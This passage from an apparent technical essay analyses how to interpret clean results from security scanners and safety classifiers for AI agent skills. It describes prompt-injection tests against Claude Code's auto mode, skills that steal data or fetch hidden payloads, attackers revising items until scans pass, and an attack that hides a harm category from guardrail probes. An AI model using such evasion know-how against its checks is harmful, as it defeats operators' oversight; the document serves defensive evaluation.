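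Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" widely known in medicine in 1983, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of it in medical journals back to 1975. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths in a series of operations. After 100 operations with no deaths, a surgeon can claim only that the risk of death is probably below 3%. The rule works well when there are more than about 30 cases.

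A test of Claude Code's auto mode shows why the attempts have to be independent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the mode against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had never seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

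If the 720 attempts are independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 3/720, or about 0.4%. But if all ten runs of each scenario must end the same way, only the 72 scenarios count, and the limit is 3/72, or about 4%. The right limit is probably in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to about 131 independent ones, for a limit of 2.3%. Nobody can estimate the correlation from these results, because every run ended the same way.

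The two limits also have different uses, and the 4% limit is the relevant one for judging whether an attacker could find an attack that works. Even if attacks succeeded every time in 1 in 25 scenarios of this kind, a sample of 72 would include none of those scenarios about 5% of the time. Running each scenario a hundred times instead of ten would hardly change that chance, but adding new scenarios would reduce it.

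The limit is higher still for any one kind of attack. If half of the scenarios involved a web browser, for example, the test would contain 36 separate browser scenarios and the limit for those alone would be about 8%.

The test is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. With permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, or twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent.

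The same attacks worked better against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with an automatic reviewer switched on. So the attacks are unlikely to have been too weak to work on any model. The drop of about 70% is also better evidence that an automatic reviewer can stop attacks than the zero result is. However, Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker would optimise them against the model in use.

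If the company used the 4% upper limit as the probability of a successful attack in its cost formulas, it would probably overstate its losses. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such cautious figures can backfire in later calculations and recommends using everything known about the problem instead. A common default is to assume before testing that every success rate is equally likely. After 72 failures, this gives an estimate of 1/74, or 1.4%, about a third of the upper limit. Another standard default gives 0.7%. Because the choice of default can double the estimate, other evidence is worth including, such as the 0.09% success rate without any permission checks.

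Treating an observed zero as a true zero can be a large mistake. *The First Positive* (2022) discusses a medical test that had produced no false positives in 13,000 cases, for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. Those data are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to 3 in 13,000, the rule of three's upper limit. If the rate is zero, every positive result is correct. If it is 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% are correct, and at 3 in 13,000, only 1.7% are.

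The same caution applies when an operator hears that a skill has caused no incidents. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, how many patients a study followed and for how long. The absence of reported thefts among a thousand users is weak evidence that a skill is safe if none of them would have noticed a theft.

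### Harm that the check did not look for or could not see

The calculations so far assume that the miss rate covers every kind of harm that matters to the operator. A check can work as designed and still return a clean result for a harmful item if it doesn't look for that kind of harm. Snyk built a test skill that looked like a deployment tool but sent the name of the user's computer to a remote server. According to Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026), a community scanner called Skill Defender found nothing wrong with the skill because its code didn't match any entry on the scanner's list of suspicious patterns. Skill Defender flagged itself as dangerous, with 20 findings, because its own files contain that list.

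Even a small gap in what a check covers can matter. If 10 of the company's 100 harmful skills did a kind of harm that its check doesn't cover, the check would miss those 10 and another 9 of the remaining 90, raising the residual risk from 0.11% to 0.20%. The company's own tests wouldn't reveal this if the collection of harmful skills it tests with had the same gap.

Auto mode's clean record on prompt injection has a similar limit. Three weeks after Anthropic published it, Willison (2026) reported security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that his attack on auto mode worked 80% of the time. Willison later added that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions planted by the attacker. If so, the attack doesn't contradict the result of the 720 attempts, which covered a different kind of threat, but it still compromises the user's computer. In a few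 of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command.

A scanner that reads only a skill's own files can miss harmful content, because the skill can tell an agent to download it from a website. Of the flagged skills analysed in flyingpenguin's *ToxicSkills Revisit*, 4.5% had their harmful content outside the package, while 3.2% had a confirmed dangerous component inside it. Because these figures cover only flagged skills, they don't show how often this happens among clean ones. They do suggest that a scanner limited to the package would miss a large part of the problem.

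The value of a clean result depends on how much the search covered. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody who answers a survey reports a burglary. If 99% of the population answered, burglary is at least rare, but if only 10% answered, it could still be common. A clean result from a scan that covered a tenth of a skill's content should be read with the same caution. If the uninspected part could run code, the operator should treat the result as indeterminate, not clean.

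A clean result also goes out of date. It applies to one version of a skill, and Xiong and Zhang found that 41.32% of ClawHub's listings had more than one. A user with fifty skills that each change once a month will receive 600 new versions in a year, and the clean results for the original fifty cover none of them. Content that a skill fetches from elsewhere can change without a new version, so comparing the skill's files with the scanned copy wouldn't reveal the change.

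Authors who can see a check's results may keep revising a harmful item until it passes. The check's miss rate against these authors can therefore be far higher than the rate measured on older attacks.

### Why no check can be right about every program

Cohen (1984) showed in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no malware scanner can always tell whether a program is a virus, which he defined as a program that infects other programs. Suppose such a scanner existed. Someone could write a program that runs the scanner on itself and infects other programs only if the scanner answers "not a virus". The scanner would be wrong either way, because the program would spread if the scanner answered "not a virus" and do nothing if it answered "virus".

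Evans reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Evans takes an arbitrary program, redirects its changes to temporary files so that it can't infect anything, and adds a final step that infects a real file. The new program is a virus if the original stops and harmless if it runs forever. A perfect virus detector could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

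Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends this to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies it to AI agents and gives the example "This agent stays within its refund limit". No automatic analysis can correctly determine whether that statement is true for every possible program.

These proofs cover all possible programs and don't show how many real ones a check will get wrong. A detector could be wrong about only one program in a trillion and still be consistent with the theorem. It could also avoid one kind of error completely. For instance, flagging every program would reduce its miss rate to zero but make it useless. Evans concludes that a detector that always answers must be wrong on some inputs but can still be right nearly all of the time.

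The theorems therefore don't explain the miss rates that researchers have measured. Xiong and Zhang's two annotators recognised the problems in the 24% of unflagged skills by reading them, so better scanners should be able to find many of those problems too. *Intent-Driven Computing* argues that the gap between what governance systems promise and what they can prove follows from mathematics, not from poor engineering. That is right about proof, but most of the misses described in this section have ordinary causes, such as a short list of patterns or a download that nobody inspected.

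The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle one program could trace another until the second stopped or repeated a state. This makes no practical difference, because even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, too many to trace.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) sets out the theoretical limit for checks on AI agents. Operators have several ways around it. One is to let a check answer "don't know" and refer difficult cases to someone else, which can avoid wrong answers, although some safe programs will then never get automatic approval.

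Another option is to make the author prove that an item is safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed verifier can certify every acceptable behaviour above a certain complexity. A single item can still come with its own proof, which a program can check efficiently, but this requires a precise definition of "safe". An author could perhaps prove that a script never opens a network connection, but probably not that a skill's written advice will never mislead an agent. Xiong and Zhang point out that the same text can have different effects on different systems, because the host decides which tools an agent may use.

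An operator can also limit what a program can do instead of predicting what it will do. Evans's proof uses a program whose changes all go to temporary files, so we know without analysing it that it can't infect the real ones. A sandbox works the same way, but it has to give the program enough access to be useful, and the remaining risk comes from that access.

Cohen still saw a use for detection after his proof. He wrote that some scheme can detect any particular virus, although every scheme has some virus that can defeat it. He suggested accepting false alarms and some misses in order to catch many viruses, and setting a threshold above which a system would report unusual activity. Operators of safety checks still make much the same compromise.

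### Does scanning give only false security?

The title of Snyk's article on skill scanners calls them "just false security". The company tested several scanners shared on ClawHub, including Skill Defender, which failed to flag the harmful test skill. Snyk also found that installing a scanner can add a risk. One called SkillGuard tried to install harmful software while claiming to update its definitions, and hundreds of users had installed it before ClawHub removed it.

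The article's evidence supports less than its title claims. A single test skill shows that Skill Defender can miss something, but not how often it does. Snyk objects mainly to scanners that search for fixed patterns and recommends its own language-model scanner as the solution, but doesn't report how many harmful skills that scanner misses. In Xiong and Zhang's audit, ClawHub's language-model scanner caught far more than static analysis but still missed 39% of the skills that warranted review.

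The value of an imperfect scanner depends on how many misses it prevents and how much its false alarms cost. Under the company's costs without reviewers, allowing all 10,000 skills would lose 100,000 units a month. The table shows the results of blocking everything a given scanner flags, assuming that the audit's rates hold for malicious skills.

| Scanner | Harmful skills let through | Harmless skills blocked | Monthly cost |
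|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Company's own check | 10 | 495 | 19,900 |
| ClawHub's language model | 39 | 1,853 | 76,000 |
| Static analysis | 78 | 457 | 87,500 |
| VirusTotal | 75 | 1,531 | 105,500 |

The language-model scanner misses more than a third of harmful skills and still saves the company about a quarter of its losses. Static analysis catches only about a fifth of harmful skills and saves an eighth of the losses. With VirusTotal's rates from this audit, blocking every flagged skill would cost more than having no scanner, because the false alarms would outweigh the prevented harm. A scanner with a high miss rate can therefore still be worth using, but only if the harm it prevents outweighs its false alarms.

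Auto mode is the best-measured example of an imperfect check that improves on what it replaces. It stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers did. Willison accepts that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points to the 11% it missed and wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

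"False security" can also mean that people become careless because they trust the check. Snyk offers no measurements of this, but the residual-risk figures indicate how careless people would have to become to outweigh the check's benefit. At a 1% base rate, a clean result from ClawHub's language-model scanner cuts the risk per skill by a factor of 2.1, so users would end up with more harmful skills than before if they installed more than 2.1 times as many. With Snyk's own check, they would have to install more than nine times as many.

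People can lose the benefit of a scan more easily by dropping another safeguard. Suppose the company normally runs skills in a sandbox that prevents 90% of the damage. An unscanned skill in the sandbox has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100 units, so its expected loss from harm is 1 unit. If ClawHub's language-model scanner passes the skill and a colleague therefore takes it out of the sandbox, the expected loss rises to 4.8 units. If the company's better check had passed it instead, the expected loss outside the sandbox would be about 1.1 units, roughly the same as before the scan. If the skill stays in the sandbox after a clean result, the expected loss falls to about 0.5 units with the ClawHub scanner and 0.1 with the company's check.

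## Reporting a clean result and checking the scheme in use

A colleague who sees a skill labelled "safe" has little reason to keep it in a sandbox. The invented company's check doesn't justify that label, because about 1 in 940 of the skills it passes is harmful. The company therefore has to choose a label that states only what the check found, and keep testing whether that label is still accurate.

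### What the label claims

| Label | What a reader may conclude | When the label is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The skill can do no harm | Almost never, because no scan can establish this |
| Verified | Someone has confirmed that the skill does what it claims | Only if the label names the fact that someone verified, such as the publisher's identity |
| No findings | The check ran and found nothing | After a completed scan, for the harms it looked for |
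| Not scanned | Nobody has checked the skill | When no scan ran or none finished |

Operators warn in their documentation that a clean result doesn't prove a skill is safe. When OpenClaw announced its VirusTotal scans, it called them "not a silver bullet" and reminded users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". Cisco writes "No findings ≠ no risk" and adds that its scanner doesn't certify security. Anthropic says on its help page that a pass "isn't a guarantee that a skill is safe in every respect". Claude looks only for skills built to misuse their access, so it won't catch one that does damage by accident.

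Users may never read these warnings. A skill that passes Claude's scan installs without any message, so a user has to open the help page to learn what a pass doesn't cover.

A short label also may not show how thorough the scan was. Cisco's published sample result reads "[OK] No findings" and gives the number of findings and the scan time, but it doesn't list the analysers that ran. Yang and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner catches far more with its language model switched on. With the error rates from their tests and a 1% base rate, the risk remaining after a clean result would be about 0.7% without the language model and between 0.06% and 0.15% with it. Someone who reads only "no findings" can't tell which risk applies.

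Programs also rely on labels. Cisco's scanner returns a field named "is_safe", and a true value means only that the scan found nothing of high or critical severity. A program that reads only this field will treat a skill with several medium-severity findings as safe, although DefenseClaw's default rules would give the same skill a warning. A name such as "no_high_findings" would be harder to misuse.

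### Whether disclaimers change what people do

The closest evidence comes from medicine, where a negative screening result might lead someone to ignore later symptoms. Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues (2000), in *False-negative results in screening programmes*, screened 6,660 abstracts and found little solid evidence on how often this happens. They also reported that in England, 90% of women who had already attended breast screening accepted their next invitation, compared with 75% of women invited for the first time. This points away from complacency, although the first group had already shown they were willing to attend.

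Not everyone takes in an explanation of the remaining risk. Petticrew and colleagues describe a study of people who had tested negative on a cystic fibrosis carrier test. Three months later, 17% believed they had no risk of having an affected child, despite written and verbal explanations that some risk remained.

Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2018), in *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*, interviewed 26 people who were diagnosed with bowel cancer after a negative screening test. The screening materials advised people to watch for symptoms, but participants took the result as an "all clear". Many didn't think about the test when symptoms appeared. Among those who did, some delayed seeing a doctor partly because of the result, though Barnett and colleagues found no strong sign that it was the main reason. The study had no comparison group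 of unscreened patients, so it can't show how much delay the results caused.

Normal medical test results don't always reassure patients. Petrie and Sherriff (2013), in *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients*, discuss a meta-analysis of tests on patients who were unlikely to have a serious disease but usually had symptoms that already worried them. Someone installing a skill is probably more like a healthy person at a routine screening, who expects good news and wants to move on.

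Advice about what to do next may be more useful than a general disclaimer. Patients interviewed for *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms* said they had delayed returning to a doctor partly because nobody had told them what to do if symptoms came back. Users are in a similar position when a skill that passed its scan starts behaving oddly.

None of these studies tested software, and together they give weak support for relying on a disclaimer. The company should still word its results accurately, but it should use technical limits for anything that matters.

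### A model result line

Suppose the invoice-formatting skill's author removes the download from setup.py and the new version comes back clean. The company could report the result as follows.

| Part | Text of the result |
|---|---|
| Result | No findings for data theft, malware or destructive commands. Some risk remains. |
| Checked | Version 2.3: the instructions and three scripts |
| Scanner and date | Scanner 4.1, 5 October 2026 |
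| Not inspected | Two images, and any web page the skill opens |
| Measured miss rate | In tests, this scanner missed 20 of 200 harmful skills (10%). We estimate that about 1 in 900 skills with this result is harmful. |
| If something looks wrong | Stop the skill and tell the security team, even though the scan found nothing. |

The line includes two numbers because a reader could mistake the 10% miss rate for the chance that this skill is harmful. The miss rate comes from a test and has a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%. The chance that the skill is harmful also depends on the company's estimate that 1% of submissions are harmful, so the company has to update that number when the estimate changes.

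Medical leaflets often leave such numbers out. Petticrew and colleagues cite a survey of Australian mammography leaflets in which 26% gave the test's sensitivity and none mentioned its specificity. They also cite preliminary, unpublished results suggesting that women understood a numerical risk better than a phrase such as "low risk". Their review also includes a recommendation to describe a normal smear result as low risk, not no risk. An operator should use "low risk" only if its own figures support it. At a 1% base rate, a clean result from ClawHub's language-model scanner cuts the risk only by about half.

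The version number should correspond to a fingerprint of the files. OpenClaw computes a fingerprint for the whole skill package, so changing any file produces a different one. The company can then attach each result to one fingerprint and show "not scanned" for any other.

An attacker could use the list of uninspected parts to decide where to hide something, but could also find those parts by uploading test skills. Most users have no way to discover them without the list. The company can publish what it inspects and keep the exact scores and thresholds private.

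### What a clean result should unlock

A clean result should let a user install the skill with only the permissions it needs for its task. The invoice formatter needs to read invoices and write documents, but not to access the network or stored passwords. If a later version requests either, someone should decide on that request separately, even if the new version also gets a clean result. OpenClaw likewise advises users to review a skill's permissions whatever the scan result.

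The company should keep the sandbox, for the reasons given in the previous section, and it should also keep the logs. If a rescan next month shows that a skill was harmful all along, the company needs to know who installed it and which files and passwords it could reach. Without logs, it would have to treat every user as affected.

Later checks should also keep running after a clean scan. Ten harmful skills pass the company's scan each month. Suppose each makes an agent attempt one harmful action, and a classifier like Claude Code's judges those actions with the 17% miss rate measured on real oversteps. The classifier would stop about eight of the ten actions, provided the two checks tend to miss different things. All ten would succeed if the company exempted skills with a clean scan from the classifier's check.

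### Auditing what the check allows

To find out how many harmful skills get through, the company has to examine some of the skills it allowed. Suppose reviewers carefully read 1,000 of last month's 9,415 clean skills, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful. If they missed nothing, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of the allowed skills, or about 28, are harmful.

This limit is slightly below 0.33%, the probability at which review becomes worthwhile, so the audit supports allowing these skills without review. The check may still have missed some harmful skills. If 10 of the 9,415 are harmful, an audit of this size will find none of them about a third of the time.

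The limit rises if the reviewers miss harmful skills. It becomes 0.33% if they catch 90% of them, and 2.2% if they catch 13.6%. The second limit is higher than the share of harmful skills among unscanned submissions, so an audit by those reviewers would be useless. The company should therefore plant known harmful skills in the sample, as it does in the review queue.

Reviewers can also be too strict when they know they are auditing. After failures at a hospital in Kent, a re-examination of 91,000 cervical smears found abnormalities in 2,200 (2.4%). Petticrew and colleagues warn that such re-examinations tend to overstate the number of misses, because the people re-reading the slides often know that something has gone wrong and have more time than usual. Many abnormalities would also never have become cancer. Auditors should work from a written definition of harm, without knowing which skills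 the check allowed.

An audit can also affect reviewers' later work. At a hospital in Great Yarmouth, a similar exercise in 1995 identified one substandard screener, and the hospital's rates of inadequate and borderline smears then rose above the accepted range. The hospital attributed the rise to a loss of confidence among the other screeners. If the company's audit finds misses, it should watch whether its reviewers start blocking more harmless skills.

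At ten minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 167 hours. The company can get more from those hours by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Suppose 1,000 of the clean skills score just below the threshold and 8,415 score lower. The company reads 600 from the first group and 400 from the second.

| Group | Clean skills | Read | Harmful skills found | Each one read stands for | Estimated harmful skills |
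|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 600 | 5 | 1.67 | 8.3 |
| Lower scores | 8,415 | 400 | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| All | 9,415 | 1,000 | 5 | | 8.3 |

The last two columns show the reweighting. Each skill that was read counts for the number of skills it represents, which gives an estimate of 8.3 harmful skills among 9,415, or 0.09%. Dividing the 5 harmful skills by the 1,000 read would give 0.5%, more than five times too high, because the riskier group makes up a much larger share of the sample than of all 9,415 skills.

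The audit found five harmful skills among the 600 near the threshold, which is 0.8%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 1.9%. This is above the 0.33% at which good reviewers are worth using and below the 2% at which blocking is worthwhile without them. The company should extend its review band to cover this group if it has the reviewers, and otherwise leave the threshold unchanged.

However, oversampling high-scoring skills leaves fewer low-scoring ones in the sample. If the company finds nothing harmful in 400 low-scoring skills, up to 0.75% of that group, or 63 skills, could still be harmful. A skill that an attacker designs to score low will be in this group, so the company shouldn't reduce its sample of low-scoring skills much further.

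If reviewers also judge every flagged skill, the company can estimate its miss rate on real traffic. With 90 harmful skills caught and an estimated 8.3 missed, the rate is 8.3/98.3, or about 8%. The company can then add the harmful skills from the audit to its test collection. It needs its own copies of the skills for this work. Anthropic, for instance, deletes the scanned copy after the scan and keeps only the result and basic metadata.

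### Appeals and rescans

Authors need a way to challenge a wrong verdict. OpenClaw asks publishers to email its security team, which reviews the case. Anthropic tells users who think a block is a mistake to edit the skill and upload it again. Re-uploading is quick for an honest author with one suspicious line to fix. But the banner on a blocked skill gives the reason for the block, so an attacker can use it to revise a harmful skill until it passes. Anthropic could limit the number of attempts and show a reviewer what changed between versions.

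Authors appeal when the check blocks a harmless skill, so appeals don't reveal the harmful skills it allows. An operator who adjusts the threshold only in response to appeals will keep raising it, and the check will miss more harmful skills. The company needs the audit to counteract this. When an appeal succeeds, the company should add the skill to its harmless test items, so that the next version of the check has to handle it correctly.

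A skill needs a rescan when it has a new version or the scanner improves, but frequent rescans produce more false alarms if the scanner's answers vary between runs. Suppose a language-model scanner has a 0.1% chance each day of newly flagging a harmless skill, independently of earlier days. Over a year, it would flag about 31% of harmless skills at least once. Cisco's scanner can reduce these false alarms by running its language model several times and keeping only the findings that most runs agree on. If a rescan flags a skill when neither the skill nor the scanner has changed, the company should have a reviewer check the skill before blocking it for all users, unless the finding matches newly identified malware.

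### When to reset the thresholds

The company should decide in advance which changes will make it look at its thresholds again.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The scanner, or the model behind it, changes | Score the stored test skills again before the new version makes decisions |
| Monthly flags fall below 515 or rise above 655 | Find out whether harmful submissions or false alarms have changed |
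| More than 0.33% of some group of allowed skills proves harmful | Send that group to reviewers |
| Reviewers' catch rate or speed changes | Recalculate both thresholds |
| A harmful skill costs about three times the estimate | Recalculate, because reviewing clean skills may now be worthwhile |
| An incident involves a kind of harm missing from the tests | Add examples and measure the miss rate again |

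The company expects 585 flags a month, and the limits of 515 and 655 allow for random variation, which alone would rarely move the count by more than 70. A count outside that range doesn't show the cause, since an attack and a faulty update can both produce more flags. Scoring a fixed set of harmless skills separates the two. If the check flags more of those skills than before, the check itself has changed.

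### Keeping a threshold while the model changes

OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate when it upgrades its moderation model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured the effect of such updates on probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and score each prompt for harm. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probe or threshold.

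The study covered 16 updates between public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Two of the updates were tested on two datasets, which made 18 cases. The first phase was mainly updates from a base model, which only continues text, to a version trained to follow instructions. The second was mostly new releases of instruction-following models and further steps in their training.

| Phase | Cases | False alarms at least doubled | False alarms fell to half or less | Smaller change |
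|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 18 | 10 | 1 | 7 |

The largest rise in the false alarm rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B v0.1 was replaced by its instruction-following version. On the company's 9,900 harmless skills a month, that would mean about 1,500 false alarms instead of 100. The share of harmful prompts detected also rose, from 40% to 79%. Detection rose in all ten cases where false alarms at least doubled.

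The one large fall in detection is more worrying. When Mistral-7B-Instruct moved from v0.1 to v0.2, detection fell from 74% to 37%, while false alarms dropped to about a twentieth of their earlier rate. An operator who watched only false alarms would have mistaken this for an improvement.

Testing the classifier with AUROC, a common measure, would not have revealed any of these changes. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and it never moved by more than 0.6 percentage points in the 18 cases. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold.

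The second phase is the better guide for an operator who already runs an instruction-following model. The error rate changed sharply in three of its nine cases, but that figure is uncertain. In both of the second-phase cases where false alarms doubled, the format of the text given to the model changed along with the model. When Shire and Kim read the models' activity at a different point in the prompt, two more second-phase cases had large falls in false alarms and none had a large rise. They also chose the cut-offs for "doubled" and "halved" after seeing some of the first results. The study shows that a frozen threshold can fail badly, but not how often this happens in commercial systems.

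In all nine first-phase cases, recalibration returned the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target. To recalibrate, Shire and Kim kept 1,000 harmless prompts, scored them with the updated model and set a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. Detection didn't always recover. For the update with the largest rise in false alarms, detection after recalibration was 63% on one dataset, down from 71% before the update, and 35% on the other, down from 40%. The nine cases also exclude the one where detection had halved.

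The stored prompts have to be protected from attackers. A 1% target on 1,000 prompts allows ten of them to score above the threshold. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those take up all ten places, and the new threshold ends up above the score of every harmless prompt. In the study, the probes caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts after this attack.

Recalibrating on live traffic instead has a similar weakness, even without tampering. One method that Shire and Kim tested keeps the share of traffic above the threshold constant. When the harmful share of traffic rose from 1% to 5%, the method raised the threshold to compensate, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

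Harmless prompts alone can't show whether the check still catches harm. In one experiment, Shire and Kim played an attacker who controls the update and tries to hide one category of harmful prompt from the probe. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without triggering either the AUROC test or a test based on harmless prompts. Testing the probe on labelled harmful prompts from each category exposed every successful attempt, but Shire and Kim designed that test after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to evade it.

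The company should therefore keep a protected set of harmful skills alongside the harmless ones and run both through every new version of its check before release. If an outside provider can change the model without notice, the company should also run them on a schedule, such as once a day. A thousand harmless skills are enough to notice the false alarm rate doubling from 5%, since the number of false alarms would rise from about 50 to 100. With a 1% target, the number would start at about 10, so the company would need several thousand harmless skills to tell a real change from chance.
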